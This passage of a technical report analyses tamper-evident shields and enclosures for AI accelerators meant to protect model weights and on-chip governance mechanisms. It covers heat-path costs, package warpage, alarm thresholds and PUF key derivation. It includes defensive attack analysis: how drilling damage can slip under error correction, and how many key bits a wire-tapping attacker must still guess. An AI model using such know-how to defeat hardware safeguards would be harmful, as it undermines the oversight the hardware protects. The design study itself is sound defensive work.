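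Encryption can protect the wires between dies without a shield. At Hot Chips 2026, AMD presented Versal Premium Gen 2, a chip with memory in the same package. ServeTheHome reports that the chip relies on always-on encryption, and that putting the memory in the package reduces the attack surface. If AI processors did the same, a probe on the interposer would pick up only encrypted data, and the encryption circuits could all be in the compute dies. The data would also need authentication, so that an attacker couldn't alter them or replay old data.

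Shielding each compute die and encrypting everything that leaves it looks like the more practical combination for an AI module. Protection dies would cover the silicon where data are unencrypted, and one company could design both parts. The main drawback is the computation needed to encrypt all memory traffic, which dedicated circuits would reduce.

### Wrapping existing hardware

Data centres cannot add built-in shields to the accelerators they already own. TamperSec, a start-up, says it is developing secure enclosures for AI hardware. It says the product stops attackers from modifying AI chips at the nanometre scale, and so from extracting confidential data, stealing model weights or disabling governance mechanisms on the chip. It has advertised for engineers to design and prototype sensor layers and conductive traces, which suggests that the product uses a mesh.

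These are the company's claims. An enclosure can prevent such modifications without sensing nanometres, though. A focused ion beam works on exposed silicon in a vacuum chamber, so the attacker first has to open the enclosure or remove the chip. Buyers should therefore ask TamperSec for the smallest hole the enclosure reliably detects, its false-alarm rate at working temperature, and the results of an outside laboratory's attacks on the seams and cable openings.

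*AI Chip Enclosures*, an undated plan for a start-up, proposes wrapping AI chips in a layer that contains a PUF. It compares the technology to the seismometers that made it possible to verify a ban on underground nuclear tests. The layer is intended to be impossible to penetrate, remove or reproduce without detection, but the plan doesn't present this as a test result.

A wrapper added by a third party can't lock the accelerator as firmly as a built-in shield, because the chip will start without the wrapper's key unless the chip's maker changes the firmware. An attacker who doesn't mind being discovered could cut the accelerator out and use it in another machine. The wrapper could still sign regular reports that it is intact, and cut the power when it detects that someone has opened it, which would clear the model from memory within seconds at normal temperatures. To make the stolen chip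 useless as well, the wrapper would need something like the charged capacitors that Petrie and Aarne suggest.

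## Heat, warpage and package size

A wrapper around an accelerator has to let heat out, and a shield inside the package has to withstand the heat and the movement it causes. Both get harder as processors use more power and get larger.

### What is shipping in late 2026

NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin NVL72, its rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, is in full production and takes in coolant at 45 °C. Hashrate Index lists the rack as entirely liquid-cooled. NVIDIA's specification doesn't list the power of a single GPU, so the best available figure is the 2,300-watt maximum from Chu and colleagues. In *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, Supermicro sizes its cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack, or about 3,150 watts for each GPU and its share of the central processors, switches and other parts.

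The main competitor is AMD's MI455X, which AMD expects customers to deploy in volume in the second half of 2026. It has 12 stacks of HBM4, against Rubin's eight, and compute dies that AMD bonds onto other dies. AMD has not disclosed its power draw. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) puts it above 2,000 watts, because a rack of 72 draws more than 245 kilowatts and most of that goes to the GPUs. The previous model, the MI355X, draws at most 1,400 watts.

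### What a layer in the heat path costs

When heat flows straight through a layer, one side becomes hotter than the other by

Δ*T* = *qt* / *k*

where *q* is the heat flux (the power per unit area), *t* the layer's thickness and *k* its thermal conductivity.

Petrie and Aarne give 1,200 watts for NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell GPU. Over 1,600 square millimetres of silicon, roughly the area of two large compute dies, that is 0.75 watts per square millimetre. Rubin's maximum power, spread over two dies at the reticle limit, comes to 1.34 watts per square millimetre. The table applies the formula to both power densities, with typical conductivities for each material.

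| Layer between the die and the cold plate | Conductivity (W/m·K) | Added at 0.75 W/mm² | Added at 1.34 W/mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 µm polymer foil | 0.2 | 190 °C | 335 °C |
| 10 µm polymer | 0.2 | 38 °C | 67 °C |
| 50 µm polymer, 5 per cent of it copper posts | 20 | 1.9 °C | 3.4 °C |
| 100 µm silicon | 120 | 0.6 °C | 1.1 °C |
| 100 µm aluminium nitride (a ceramic) | 170 | 0.4 °C | 0.8 °C |
| 1 µm silicon oxide | 1.4 | 0.5 °C | 1.0 °C |

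The last column slightly overstates the average for Rubin, because the memory and the input and output dies produce some of the 2,300 watts. But the busiest parts of a compute die produce more heat per square millimetre than average, so the added temperature would be higher there.

To judge these numbers, suppose the die may reach 105 °C and the coolant is at 45 °C. That leaves 60 degrees for everything between the transistors and the water. Each extra degree then reduces the power the chip can use by about 1.6 per cent, or 38 watts of Rubin's 2,300. Chipmakers care about amounts this small. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) reports that Samsung expects a new way of bonding memory dies to permit coolant 1 to 2 °C warmer, or 4 per cent more power, and counts this as a benefit.

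A separate layer also adds thermal resistance where it touches its neighbours, and this can exceed the resistance of the layer itself. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Thermal Performance of High Thermal Conductivity TIM for Large Advanced Package*, measured three thermal interface materials under a lid at the packaging company SPIL. They heated a die of 24.9 by 24.9 millimetres with 100 watts and divided the temperature difference between the die and the lid by the power. The thermal resistance was 0.107 °C per watt for a silicon-based material, 0.039 for graphite and 0.009 for a metal alloy. The silicon-based and graphite materials conducted heat about 40 per cent less well than their suppliers' figures implied, because those figures leave out the contact between surfaces.

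The die and lid account for 0.0025 °C per watt of each result. At Rubin's heat flux, the interface alone would add about 87 °C with the silicon-based material, 30 °C with graphite and 5 °C with the alloy. Placing a ceramic plate with buried tracks under the lid would therefore add about 6 °C with the alloy, most of it from the extra interface and less than 1 °C from the ceramic.

### Which shields can sit there

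Shields made of silicon, metal or very thin oxide can go in the heat path. A protection die like the one in AMD's Versal TR would add about 2 °C at Rubin's flux if the maker thinned it to 100 micrometres and joined it with a micrometre of oxide. A polymer glue 10 micrometres thick would add 67 °C instead, so the bonding method matters much more than the extra silicon. AMD already stacks dies in the MI455X. In stacked processors, the lower die can also overheat, but a sensor die produces little heat of its own.

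The copper track that Miki and colleagues set into trenches in the silicon hardly affects heat flow, since copper conducts heat better than the silicon it replaces. If the two polymer layers around CEA-Leti's track were 10 micrometres thick in total, they would make Rubin 67 °C hotter. The same shield could work well on a smartcard chip that uses a fraction of a watt.

The flexible covers and envelopes from bank modules cannot go there. Even if copper made up 100 of the 243 micrometres in the cover that Immler and colleagues built, the polymer would add over 900 °C by the formula, so the processor would shut down or fail almost at once. Copper posts through the foil might make a thinner version workable. Posts 0.1 millimetres wide, with centres 0.4 millimetres apart, would fill 5 per cent of the area and leave room for one 0.1-millimetre track between neighbours. The foil would still need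 a good thermal interface on each side.

Future packages may not have a lid. Ahmad and colleagues describe a TSMC test package with four heater dies and eight memory stacks, cooled with 40 °C water. It could dissipate 1,900 to 2,300 watts with a lid and a conventional cold plate, and 2,500 to 3,000 watts without the lid. Pumping more than 4 litres a minute helped neither version, because the thermal interface had become the bottleneck. Rubin's maximum power is at the top of the range with a lid, so designers of hotter chips have a strong reason to leave the lid off, which would also remove any seal across its edge.

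TSMC also etched tiny pillars into the backs of the dies and ran water directly over them. This design dissipated 4,000 watts at 4 litres a minute and 5,300 at 8. It removes the thermal interface, but it puts coolant where a backside shield would go. The pillars could instead be etched into a protection die bonded on top, which would make the chip one or two degrees hotter. TSMC had to develop new sealants to hold the water in while the package bent, and its test package passed a moisture test without leaking. The sealed cover lies very close to the silicon and could be a good place for a sensor.

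### Moving the boundary outside the cold plate

A boundary that encloses the cold plate adds no thermal resistance, but it needs a hole for each coolant line.

The coolant flow determines the size of the hole. According to TechRadar, NVIDIA's coolant enters at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C. A litre of water absorbs about 4,200 joules per degree, so removing 2,300 watts takes 3.3 litres a minute. At 2 metres a second, that flow needs a bore of about 6 millimetres. Each accelerator therefore needs two openings, each 20 times as wide as the 0.3-millimetre hole that Immler and colleagues designed their mesh to detect.

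An attacker who pushes a tool into the coolant pipe must still get through its wall to reach the protected electronics. The inner walls of the pipe and the cold plate are therefore effectively part of the boundary, and the designer has to protect them too. Piercing the pipe wall while the machine runs would cause a leak that a pressure or moisture sensor could detect. With the coolant drained and the power off, there would be no leak, so the pipe wall needs a mesh around it or a barrier at the pipe's entrance.

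Petrie and Aarne suggest a layer that lets liquid through but blocks tools. A plate drilled with about 400 holes of 0.3 millimetres would have the same open area as the 6-millimetre pipe. Pushing water through such a plate, if it were 5 millimetres thick, would take roughly 5 to 10 kilopascals, which an ordinary pump can easily supply. Fine tracks could run between the holes. Clogging is the main risk. Ahmad and colleagues report that Microsoft spent six months running an NVIDIA GH200 processor with much finer cooling channels etched into its silicon, and recorded 9 possible clogging events, most of them early on, in about 4,370 observations. That is encouraging for wider holes, but a plate inside a sealed enclosure would be hard to clean.

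Air cooling is far harder than liquid cooling to combine with a closed boundary, because a given volume of water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air. Cooling a 700-watt accelerator with air that warms by 15 °C takes about 39 litres of air a second. At 3 metres a second, that flow needs an opening of about 130 square centimetres. Petrie and Aarne propose filling such openings with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inwards. A radio sensor inside the enclosure would check the foam's shape. The design would mainly help older, air-cooled hardware.

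A designer could also use the cold plate as the roof of the boundary and put a mesh only around the sides and underneath. The coolant would then stay outside the boundary, so the mesh would need no openings for pipes. An attacker could drill down through the cold plate, so its base would need a monitored layer, such as the ceramic plate with tracks. Brazing the ceramic to the copper would avoid most of the 5 °C rise from a second interface.

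### A sealed loop inside

Petrie and Aarne's other layout keeps all the coolant that touches the accelerator inside the enclosure, so no tube leads from outside to the cold plate. A pump circulates the coolant past the cold plate and through a heat exchanger at the boundary, where the heat passes through thin metal plates to the building's water.

The exchanger needs a temperature difference to work, and the die becomes hotter by the same amount. If both loops carry the same flow, the difference is

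Δ*T* = *P* / (*UA*)

where *P* is the power, *A* the area of the plates and *U* the heat they pass per unit area and degree. With *U* at about 3,000 watts per square metre and degree, typical for a small plate exchanger, keeping the difference to 2.5 °C for 2,300 watts takes 0.3 square metres of plate. As a stack of plates, that makes a block of about 0.6 litres. A tray of four accelerators would need about 2.5 litres in a space already crowded with boards and pipes. Half the plate area would make the penalty 5 °C, or about 8 per cent of the power the chip can use.

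The operator could compensate by supplying cooler water, say at 42.5 °C instead of 45 °C. But NVIDIA chose warm water partly so that data centres could do without chillers, and cooler water would work against that aim.

The loop puts a pump, seals and a fixed amount of coolant inside an enclosure that nobody should open. Pumping 3.3 litres a minute against 50 kilopascals takes a negligible amount of power, under 10 watts, but a failed pump stops the accelerator. Two pumps in parallel would help but take up more space. The loop has one security benefit. Its pressure should stay steady when the temperature does, so a drop would reveal a pierced exchanger plate, even if the outer water had already replaced the lost coolant's volume, as long as the inner loop runs at a higher pressure than the outer one.

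For a new liquid-cooled tray, running the coolant lines through a well-designed barrier looks like the better choice. It adds no temperature rise and keeps the pump outside, where staff can replace it. The sealed loop makes sense if the buyer can't accept any opening and has room for it.

### How far a large package bends

Packages warp because their materials expand at different rates when heated. *2.5D MCM (Multi-chip Module) Technology Development for Advanced Package* (Yip, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) gives these rates as about 4 millionths per degree for silicon, 15 for the substrate and 20 for the underfill, the resin between the interposer and the substrate. The group, at the chip designer MediaTek, built an 85-by-85-millimetre package with two silicon interposers, memory stacks and a copper stiffener ring. It bowed by 198 micrometres at 25 °C and by 153 micrometres in the opposite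 direction at 250 °C, about the temperature of soldering.

Their other version, which had plain silicon filler dies in place of half the memory stacks, bowed by 250 and 173 micrometres, so the layout of the dies matters as well as the size. Lin and colleagues simulated a package with embedded bridges and got 115 and 56 micrometres. A substrate core that expands less reduced these to 94 and 43 micrometres.

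If the MediaTek package's bow changed steadily between the two measured temperatures, it would change by about 1.6 micrometres per degree. *Designing High-Performance and Thermally Feasible Multi-Chiplet Architectures enabled by Non-bendable Glass Interposer* (2025) assumes that a processor cycles between 25 and 105 °C. Over those 80 degrees, the bow would change by about 125 micrometres. The real change is less even because resins soften as they warm.

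Bending alone barely stretches a mesh, and the damage comes instead from parts that slide past each other. A bow of 198 micrometres over the 60 millimetres from the centre to a corner gives a radius of curvature of about 9 metres. A track 1 millimetre from the plane whose length stays constant would stretch by about 0.01 per cent, which copper tolerates easily.

### Sliding at the edges

Imagine a sheet that expands like silicon lying loose on a substrate. When both warm up, a point on the sheet at distance *L* from the centre slides relative to the substrate by

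δ = Δα Δ*T* *L*

where Δα is the difference in expansion. With a difference of 10 millionths per degree, 80 degrees and 60 millimetres, δ is 48 micrometres. In a real package, adhesive and underfill hold the parts together, so some of the mismatch becomes stress and bending instead of movement. The calculation gives the upper limit, and it shows what a joint at the corner has to absorb.

A 48-micrometre shift is about a quarter of the pitch of a mesh with 100-micrometre tracks and gaps. If both halves of the mesh are in the same foil, they move together and stay aligned. If one half is on the silicon or lid and the other is on the substrate, contact pads have to be about 50 micrometres larger than the connection needs. In the same arrangement, two overlapping electrodes 200 micrometres wide would lose about a quarter of their overlap and therefore of their capacitance.

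An adhesive has to absorb the movement by shearing. Its shear strain is the sliding distance divided by its thickness, so a bond 50 micrometres thick would shear by nearly 100 per cent. Hard epoxies usually crack at a few per cent strain. A soft silicone adhesive half a millimetre thick would shear by about 10 per cent and last for years.

This works against tamper evidence. The brittle adhesive that Tolk wanted for tags may break on a hot package even if nobody tampers with it. A soft, thick bond survives the heat, but it also gives an attacker room for a blade and a surface that is easier to glue back. One option is to hold the lid with a soft adhesive and detect tampering with a brittle, particle-filled patch placed where the movement is small. On a package of 70 by 105 millimetres, the middle of a long edge is 35 millimetres from the centre and would slide by 28 micrometres, compared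 with about 50 at a corner. An attacker would then prefer the corners, so the soft adhesive there would need some other protection, such as embedded tungsten particles that show up on X-rays.

Ordinary packages also fail at their corners. When Yip and colleagues cycled their packages between −40 and 125 °C, the version with filler dies failed after 200 cycles, with cracks in the underfill at the corners of the interposer. After they thinned the interposer from 100 to 50 micrometres and made the solder bumps taller, the package survived 1,000 cycles. Lin and colleagues describe similar cracking in moulding compound at the corners of the dies. A shield that runs through the compound or across an interposer corner would be exposed to these stresses, and a crack might cut its track.

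Repeated strain also fatigues metal. A solder joint 0.25 millimetres tall in a ring around the package, as Buer and Kaufmann's design would need, would shear by 19 per cent if it had to absorb the full 48 micrometres. As a rough rule, the number of cycles that solder survives falls with the square of the strain. A workload change that moves the temperature by 20 degrees strains the joint a quarter as much as an 80-degree change, so the joint survives about 16 times as many of these smaller cycles. But a server may go through several of them a day and switch off completely only a few times a year, so the smaller cycles can still cause most of the damage.

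A shield made from the same laminate as the substrate expands at the same rate, but the two still move against each other when their temperatures differ. If the shield is 20 degrees hotter, it will slide by 18 micrometres at 60 millimetres from the centre. A slack fold in the foil can absorb that. Even with the foil pulled straight, a 48-micrometre slide would strain 20 millimetres of free foil by only about 0.24 per cent. In the ageing tests by Immler and colleagues, however, the capacitances that drifted most were in folded flaps without resin. Resin around the fold would steady the reading but also take away some of the slack.

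### Effects on the readings

Temperature affects every electrical measurement. An 80-degree rise increases the resistance of a copper mesh by about 31 per cent, roughly 200 times the change caused by bridging two runs of a track on a large die.

Heat disturbs capacitive meshes mainly when it is uneven. If the plastic film in Immler's cover thickens by 50 millionths per degree and nothing else changes, each 50-picofarad capacitor loses 2.5 femtofarads per degree. These changes cancel when both capacitors in a pair warm equally, but if one is 8 degrees hotter than the other, the difference between their capacitances shifts as much as it would for a 0.2-millimetre hole. Immler and colleagues tested their covers in a chamber with a uniform temperature. A cover beside a GPU would have a hot end and a cold end, so a buyer should ask for a test with a heater in place of the processor.

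Heat changes the size of the whole enclosure around a radio sensor. An aluminium case that warms by 40 degrees grows by about 0.09 per cent, which shifts its resonances by the same proportion, or about 8 megahertz at 9 gigahertz. That is more than half the spacing between the frequencies that Staat and colleagues used. A lid that moves by 100 micrometres can change the length of a reflected path by 200 micrometres, which is 0.6 per cent of a wavelength at 9 gigahertz and 4 per cent at 60 gigahertz. The higher frequencies that Staat and colleagues suggest would therefore make the sensor more sensitive to warpage as well as to needles.

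Optical readings depend on angle. When a package's bow changes by 125 micrometres, a patch at its corner tilts by about 0.24 degrees. In Pappu's experiment, a change of a tenth of a degree completely changed the laser speckle. A reader would have to find the right angle again for each measurement, or measure only when the package is at its enrolment temperature. Reflective-particle tags are easier to read because the reader only has to return to within about a millimetre of its original position.

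If cooling water is already flowing when a server starts, the package begins near 45 °C in any season, so start-up readings should repeat well. A running machine still needs some way to compensate for drift.

### Bigger packages

TSMC (2026) says it now produces interposers 5.5 times the reticle limit. It plans interposers 14 times the limit for 2028, enough for about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks, and larger ones for 2029. Tom's Hardware (*TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*, 2026) expects a 9.5-times version to use a substrate of 120 by 150 millimetres in 2027. Intel says its bridge-based packages reach 8 times the limit today and will pass 12 times by 2028.

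The table gives each package's edge length and area, and the upper limit on sliding at the corner of a silicon-like sheet covering the whole package.

| Package | Size (mm) | Edge (mm) | Area (mm²) | Sliding at the corner (µm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel server processor, shipping | 70 × 105 | 350 | 7,350 | 50 |
| TSMC, 5.5 reticles, shipping | about 100 × 100 | 400 | 10,000 | 57 |
| TSMC, 9.5 reticles, planned for 2027 | 120 × 150 | 540 | 18,000 | 77 |
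| Intel, over 12 reticles, planned | 120 × 180 | 600 | 21,600 | 87 |
| Intel test sample, 2026 | 240 × 240 | 960 | 57,600 | 136 |

Bending grows faster with package length than sliding does, because at a given curvature the bow increases with the square of the length. The MediaTek package's bow of 198 micrometres at 85 millimetres would become about 1.6 millimetres at 240 millimetres. Ahmad and colleagues saw Intel's 240-millimetre sample at a conference in 2026 and describe its warpage as severe.

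Larger packages also leave less space around them on the board. Tom's Hardware notes that the 5.5-reticle package needs a substrate of more than 100 by 100 millimetres, close to the limit of OAM 2.0, a standard for plug-in accelerator boards measuring 102 by 165 millimetres. A protective frame 5 millimetres wide around a 100-millimetre package would stick out over both long sides of the board. An enclosure therefore has to surround the entire board, unless the designer uses a custom board.

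A single-layer mesh with a 200-micrometre pitch needs about 37 metres of track to cover one side of the 70-by-105-millimetre package, and 90 metres for the 120-by-150-millimetre package planned for 2027. Etching faults increase roughly in proportion to area. If 98 per cent of covers for the smaller package have no faults, the same process would yield about 95 per cent for the 120-by-150-millimetre size and 85 per cent for the 240-millimetre size.

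A faulty cover costs little if it fails inspection before assembly, but a fault in a shield formed on the finished package can waste the compute dies and memory underneath. TSMC has reached yields above 98 per cent on its 5.5-reticle packages, according to Tom's Hardware, so an extra shielding step that succeeds 98 per cent of the time would roughly double the losses.

Track can also fail in service, causing a false alarm. If the cover of the smaller package fails about once a century, a cover for the 2027 package would fail about every 41 years at the same rate per metre. A fleet of 100,000 would then have about 2,450 false alarms a year instead of 1,000. But the operator would need fewer of the larger packages for the same work. Going from 5.5 to 9.5 reticles raises the silicon area by 73 per cent and the package area by about 80 per cent, so the length of track per unit of computing hardly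 changes. The edge, where the seam is, grows by only 35 per cent. However, each false alarm would take more hardware out of service.

### Limits and costs

Ordinary polymer conducts heat too poorly to sit between a processor and its cold plate, whatever the buyer's budget. Fillers can raise a polymer's conductivity to perhaps 5 watts per metre-kelvin, but a 50-micrometre layer would still add about 13 °C at Rubin's heat flux, a fifth of the temperature allowance. A shield there has to be silicon, metal or ceramic, and designers have to pay for a good bond.

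Package makers can reduce the difference in expansion between silicon and laminate by changing the materials. Scott, of Intel Foundry, reports that glass substrates stay flat through processing steps in which organic ones warp. A glass that expands by 9 millionths per degree would halve both the mismatch with silicon and the sliding, which would fall to about 24 micrometres in the example above. Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* describes a lid assembled from simpler parts that could reduce warpage by up to 30 per cent. Chipmakers are paying for these improvements anyway, because warped packages are hard to solder and cool, so a shield would benefit at no extra cost.

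Whoever builds the tray bears most of the engineering costs of coolant barriers, heat exchangers, slack folds and spare track. TSMC plans to join 40 reticles' worth of silicon, about 34,000 square millimetres, on a single wafer in 2029. For a processor that size, a boundary around the package would be nearly the same surface as a boundary around the tray.

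## Thresholds, keys and acceptance tests

Tampering changes a package's readings, but so do heat, bending and ageing. The designer therefore has to decide in advance how large a change counts as tampering.

### Distances within and between units

A fingerprint usually consists of many values, and the distance between two readings is the number or share of values that differ. The within-unit distance is between two readings of the same untouched package, and the between-unit distance is between readings of different packages. In Pappu's speckle experiment, the within-unit distance averaged 25 per cent of the bits and the between-unit distance 50 per cent. If the ranges of the two distances are far apart, the fingerprint identifies units reliably.

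Detecting tampering is harder than telling units apart, because a drilled package still gives a reading similar to its original one. The circuit in the capacitive cover built by Immler and colleagues rounds each of 128 capacitance differences to one of 40 intervals. Two different covers would differ in about 120 of the 128 values. Temperature changes up to about five values on an untouched cover, and a repaired 0.3-millimetre hole changed eight. A threshold of 60 values would detect every swapped cover but miss the repaired hole. Buyers should therefore ask for a third distance, between readings of one unit before and after an attack.

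### Moving the threshold

Suppose the software boils each reading down to a single score. On intact units the score follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attack raises it by 8. A higher alarm threshold then gives fewer false alarms and more misses:

| Threshold | False alarms per check | Misses per attack | False alarms in 100,000 packages checked daily |
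|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 32,000 | about 1,160 a year |
| 4.75 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,700 | about 37 a year |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 44 | one every 28 years |

The fleet figures are for 100,000 packages, each checked once a day, which makes 36.5 million checks a year. At one false alarm per million checks, that is about 37 false alarms a year.

The last row deserves some suspicion. Such figures usually come from extending a bell curve fitted to a few thousand readings, because almost nobody tests a sensor a billion times. Loose connectors and power glitches produce extreme readings more often than the curve predicts.

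A monitor that runs continuously needs a much lower false-alarm rate per check. At 38 milliseconds a sweep, the cover's circuit makes about 820 million sweeps a year, so one false alarm per million sweeps would mean 820 a year on every package. The usual remedy is to require several high readings in a row. If noise alone pushes one sweep in a thousand over the threshold, four high readings in a row occur by chance about once in a trillion sweeps, or 82 times a year across the fleet. But the alarm then takes about 150 milliseconds, and repetition doesn't help against drift, since a package that reads high from warmth will still read high on the next sweep.

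### From a reading to a key

A device that derives its key from the reading first sorts each value into one of a fixed set of intervals, a step called quantization. In Immler's cover the intervals are 500 points wide on the circuit's own scale, and a point is about 0.013 femtofarads. Suppose a value is 980 at enrolment, in the interval from 500 to 1,000. A little noise could push it into the next interval, so the factory stores its distance from the middle of the interval, here 230, as helper data. If the value later reads 1,060, the device subtracts 230 and gets 830, which is in the original interval. Any change smaller than 250 points, or about 3.3 femtofarads, does not affect the result.

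Noise will still occasionally push a value into the wrong interval. If each value has a 0.1 per cent chance of this, about 12 per cent of starts will have at least one error among the 128 values. An error-correcting code can correct these errors. It is a set of bit strings, called codewords, that differ enough from one another for a decoder to find the right one even when some bits are wrong.

The smallest useful code has two codewords, 000 and 111. Suppose the enrolled bits are 101. The factory picks a codeword at random, say 111, and adds the two strings bit by bit without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. It stores the result, 010, as more helper data. Later the sensor reads 100, with the last bit wrong. The device adds the helper data and gets 110. The nearest codeword is 111, and adding the helper data to it gives back the enrolled bits, 101.

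Helper data also leaks information about the enrolled bits. Anyone who reads the stored 010 knows that those bits were either 010 or 101, so a three-bit reading holds only one bit of secret information. Larger codes also leak information, and the more errors they correct, the more they leak.

Finally, the device hashes the corrected bits into a fixed-length key. One wrong bit produces an unrelated key. In a common variant, the random codeword itself encodes the secret, so the device doesn't need the hash and the owner can enrol a new key later, for example after shipping. Either way, the device tests the key by trying to decrypt data with it, and treats a failure as tampering.

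### A code repairs damage as well as noise

A longer standard code, with 255-bit codewords, corrects up to 18 wrong bits and carries 131 secret bits. If temperature and noise flip each bit with a probability of 2 per cent, about five bits will be wrong in a typical start. More than 18 will be wrong only about once in 800,000 starts, a failure rate that an operator would accept.

The code corrects bits flipped by a drill just as it corrects bits flipped by heat. Damage that flips ten bits would go undetected in about 94 per cent of starts, because noise seldom adds more than eight. An attacker can hide more damage by working at the enrolment temperature, where noise flips few bits and nearly all 18 corrections are available. The two holes that Tuyls and colleagues made in their coating flipped 14 of 90 bits. On a larger coating with 85 such sensors, enough for 255 bits, the same holes would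 still flip about 14, and this code would correct them all.

A code that corrects only ten errors would be stricter but would reject an intact package about once in 70 starts. Reducing the noise works better. If averaging and compensation cut the bit error rate to 0.5 per cent, a code that corrects nine errors would fail only about once in a million starts.

Designers of other PUFs often improve reliability by ignoring the noisiest cells, where a cell is one measured value, such as a capacitance difference. In *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022) reject this for enclosures because tampering could go undetected wherever a cell is ignored.

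### Large shifts that count as small errors

Many codes count how many values are wrong but not how far each has moved. Immler and Uppund calculated how much damage this hides in *New Insights to Key Derivation for Tamper-Evident Physical Unclonable Functions*. Designers often label the intervals so that neighbours differ in one bit, since noise usually moves a value only to the next interval. With 16 intervals, the labels run from 0000 to 1000, so the two ends of the scale also differ in one bit. A hole that moves a value from one end to the other counts as one wrong bit. Reed–Solomon codes, which correct whole symbols instead of bits, have a similar weakness because they count any change to a symbol as one error.

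Immler and Uppund propose a code that corrects a value only if it has shifted by no more than a small, fixed number of intervals. A larger shift in even one value makes the key derivation fail. They calculated that 128 cells with the noise and spread of the coating by Tuyls and colleagues would supply about 439 unpredictable bits. The helper data would reveal at most 120 of these, leaving at least 319. Very wide intervals without a code would leave 231 to 267. By their measure, the new scheme was also almost twice as sensitive to damage across the whole device.

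The device could instead use an ordinary code and check afterwards how far it had to move each value. Immler and Uppund warn that the device then reconstructs the correct key before it decides to reject it.

The width of the intervals matters too. If eight intervals are equally likely at enrolment, every symbol is equally hard to guess. But on the cover's scale, the two middle intervals would each be about 710 points wide, while the outermost would stretch from about 2,580 to the end of the range at 10,000. A value in the outermost interval could move by thousands of points without changing its symbol.

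### What the attacker still has to guess

An attacker may not need the device to produce the right key. As with the coating, most of the values are still right after the drilling, so someone who copies them from an internal wire could use the owner's error correction to recover some of the rest.

Garb and colleagues treat this as a wiretap channel, which Aaron Wyner described in a 1975 paper. In Wyner's model, an eavesdropper receives a noisier copy of a message than the intended recipient, and a suitable code lets the recipient read the message while the eavesdropper learns almost nothing. Here the recipient is the owner, who reads an intact mesh through noise and temperature drift, and the eavesdropper is the attacker, who reads a drilled one.

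The group used measurements of Immler's covers to simulate 100,000 readings and estimate how often each symbol changes in both cases. They then built a polar code, which combines 128 equally noisy symbols into 128 positions that vary widely in reliability. Some positions are unreliable even for the owner, so the code fills them with fixed values. The attacker can also read some of the reliable positions, so the code fills those with random symbols. The remaining positions, which only the owner can read, hold the secret.

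With eight intervals, the owner could reliably read 102 positions, which gave 306 bits, and the attacker could read 22 of those positions. Garb and colleagues estimated that recovering the rest would take about 2¹⁰⁰ guesses. At 20 °C, an intact unit failed to produce its key in one to four of every million starts, depending on the decoder. Finer rounding was less secure at similar reliability, with estimates of about 2³⁵ guesses for 16 intervals and 2⁵⁹ for 32.

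The figure of 2¹⁰⁰ is too high. Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, point out that the hole destroys only 23 of the 128 cells. Each cell holds three bits, so the attacker has to guess at most 69 bits, whichever code is used. A million processors that each test a billion keys a second could try every possibility in about a week. Maringer and Hiller also calculated that reaching 100 bits at this reliability takes at least 389 cells, unless the helper data leaks part of the secret.

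Their own analysis starts from helper data that doesn't leak. The distance to the middle of an interval can reveal something, because a large distance is possible only in a wide interval. Their scheme instead stores

*w* = (*F*(*x*) − *F*(*q*)) / *p*

where *F*(*x*) is the probability that a cell's value is below *x*, *q* is the lower edge of the interval and *p* is the probability of the whole interval. A *w* of 0.3 means that the value lies 30 per cent of the way through its interval, measured by probability. Every *w* between 0 and 1 is equally likely in every interval, so it says nothing about which interval is the right one.

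Maringer and Hiller then consider two attackers. The digital attacker drills one hole, taps the wire that carries the measured values and gets only one noisy reading, because the device then detects the damage. Each cell contributes secrecy in proportion to the share of cells the hole destroys. With eight equally likely intervals and 18 per cent of the cells destroyed, that is about 0.54 bits per cell, so a very large mesh would need about 240 cells for every 128 bits of secrecy. Smaller meshes lose more to error correction. The table gives the number of cells needed to keep failures to one per million starts.

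| Cells destroyed by the attack | Security level | Cells needed at the very least | Cells proven to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 128 bits | 850 | 3,178 |
| 10 per cent | 256 bits | 1,398 | 6,072 |
| 18 per cent | 128 bits | 459 | 1,508 |
| 18 per cent | 256 bits | 760 | 2,916 |

With four intervals instead of eight, 1,399 cells are enough for 128 bits at 18 per cent. That number hardly changes if the requirement is one failure per billion starts.

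Multiplying the first and third columns gives a rule of thumb for how many cells an attack must destroy. For 128 bits, that is at least about 85 cells, and around 300 for the existing proof to apply. A hole in the 2019 cover destroys about 23. Finer tracks would help by adding cells and making each hole cut more electrodes. For example, if a mesh has 32 electrodes in each layer and a 0.3-millimetre hole cuts two in each, the hole destroys between 62 and 92 of the 512 cells. That is close to the minimum of 85 but well below the 300 needed for the proof.

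The analog attacker connects instruments directly to the electrodes and repeats the measurement until the noise averages out. Maringer and Hiller assume that this takes more holes and destroys 36 per cent of the cells, but they don't justify the figure. With four intervals, the method still needs only 1,399 cells to guarantee 128 bits. With 16 equally likely intervals it needs 5,983, and with 32 it can't guarantee 128 bits even with 20,000 cells. Narrow intervals make the owner's noisy reading unreliable while the attacker's clean one stays accurate, so coarse rounding is safer as well as easier to build.

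The analysis leaves out temperature drift and assumes that the cells vary independently. Maringer and Hiller also don't construct a code that reaches their figures. Until someone does, the safest design puts the measuring circuit and key derivation in the same chip, so that no exposed wire carries the raw values.

### Drift and ageing

Immler and colleagues chose the width *Q* of their intervals with

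*Q* = 2*y*σ + 2*d*

where σ is the noise, *y* the number of standard deviations to tolerate and *d* an allowance for temperature drift. With σ at 39 points, *y* at 3.29 and *d* at 130, *Q* comes to about 517 points, which they rounded to 500. Half of the tolerance is therefore for temperature.

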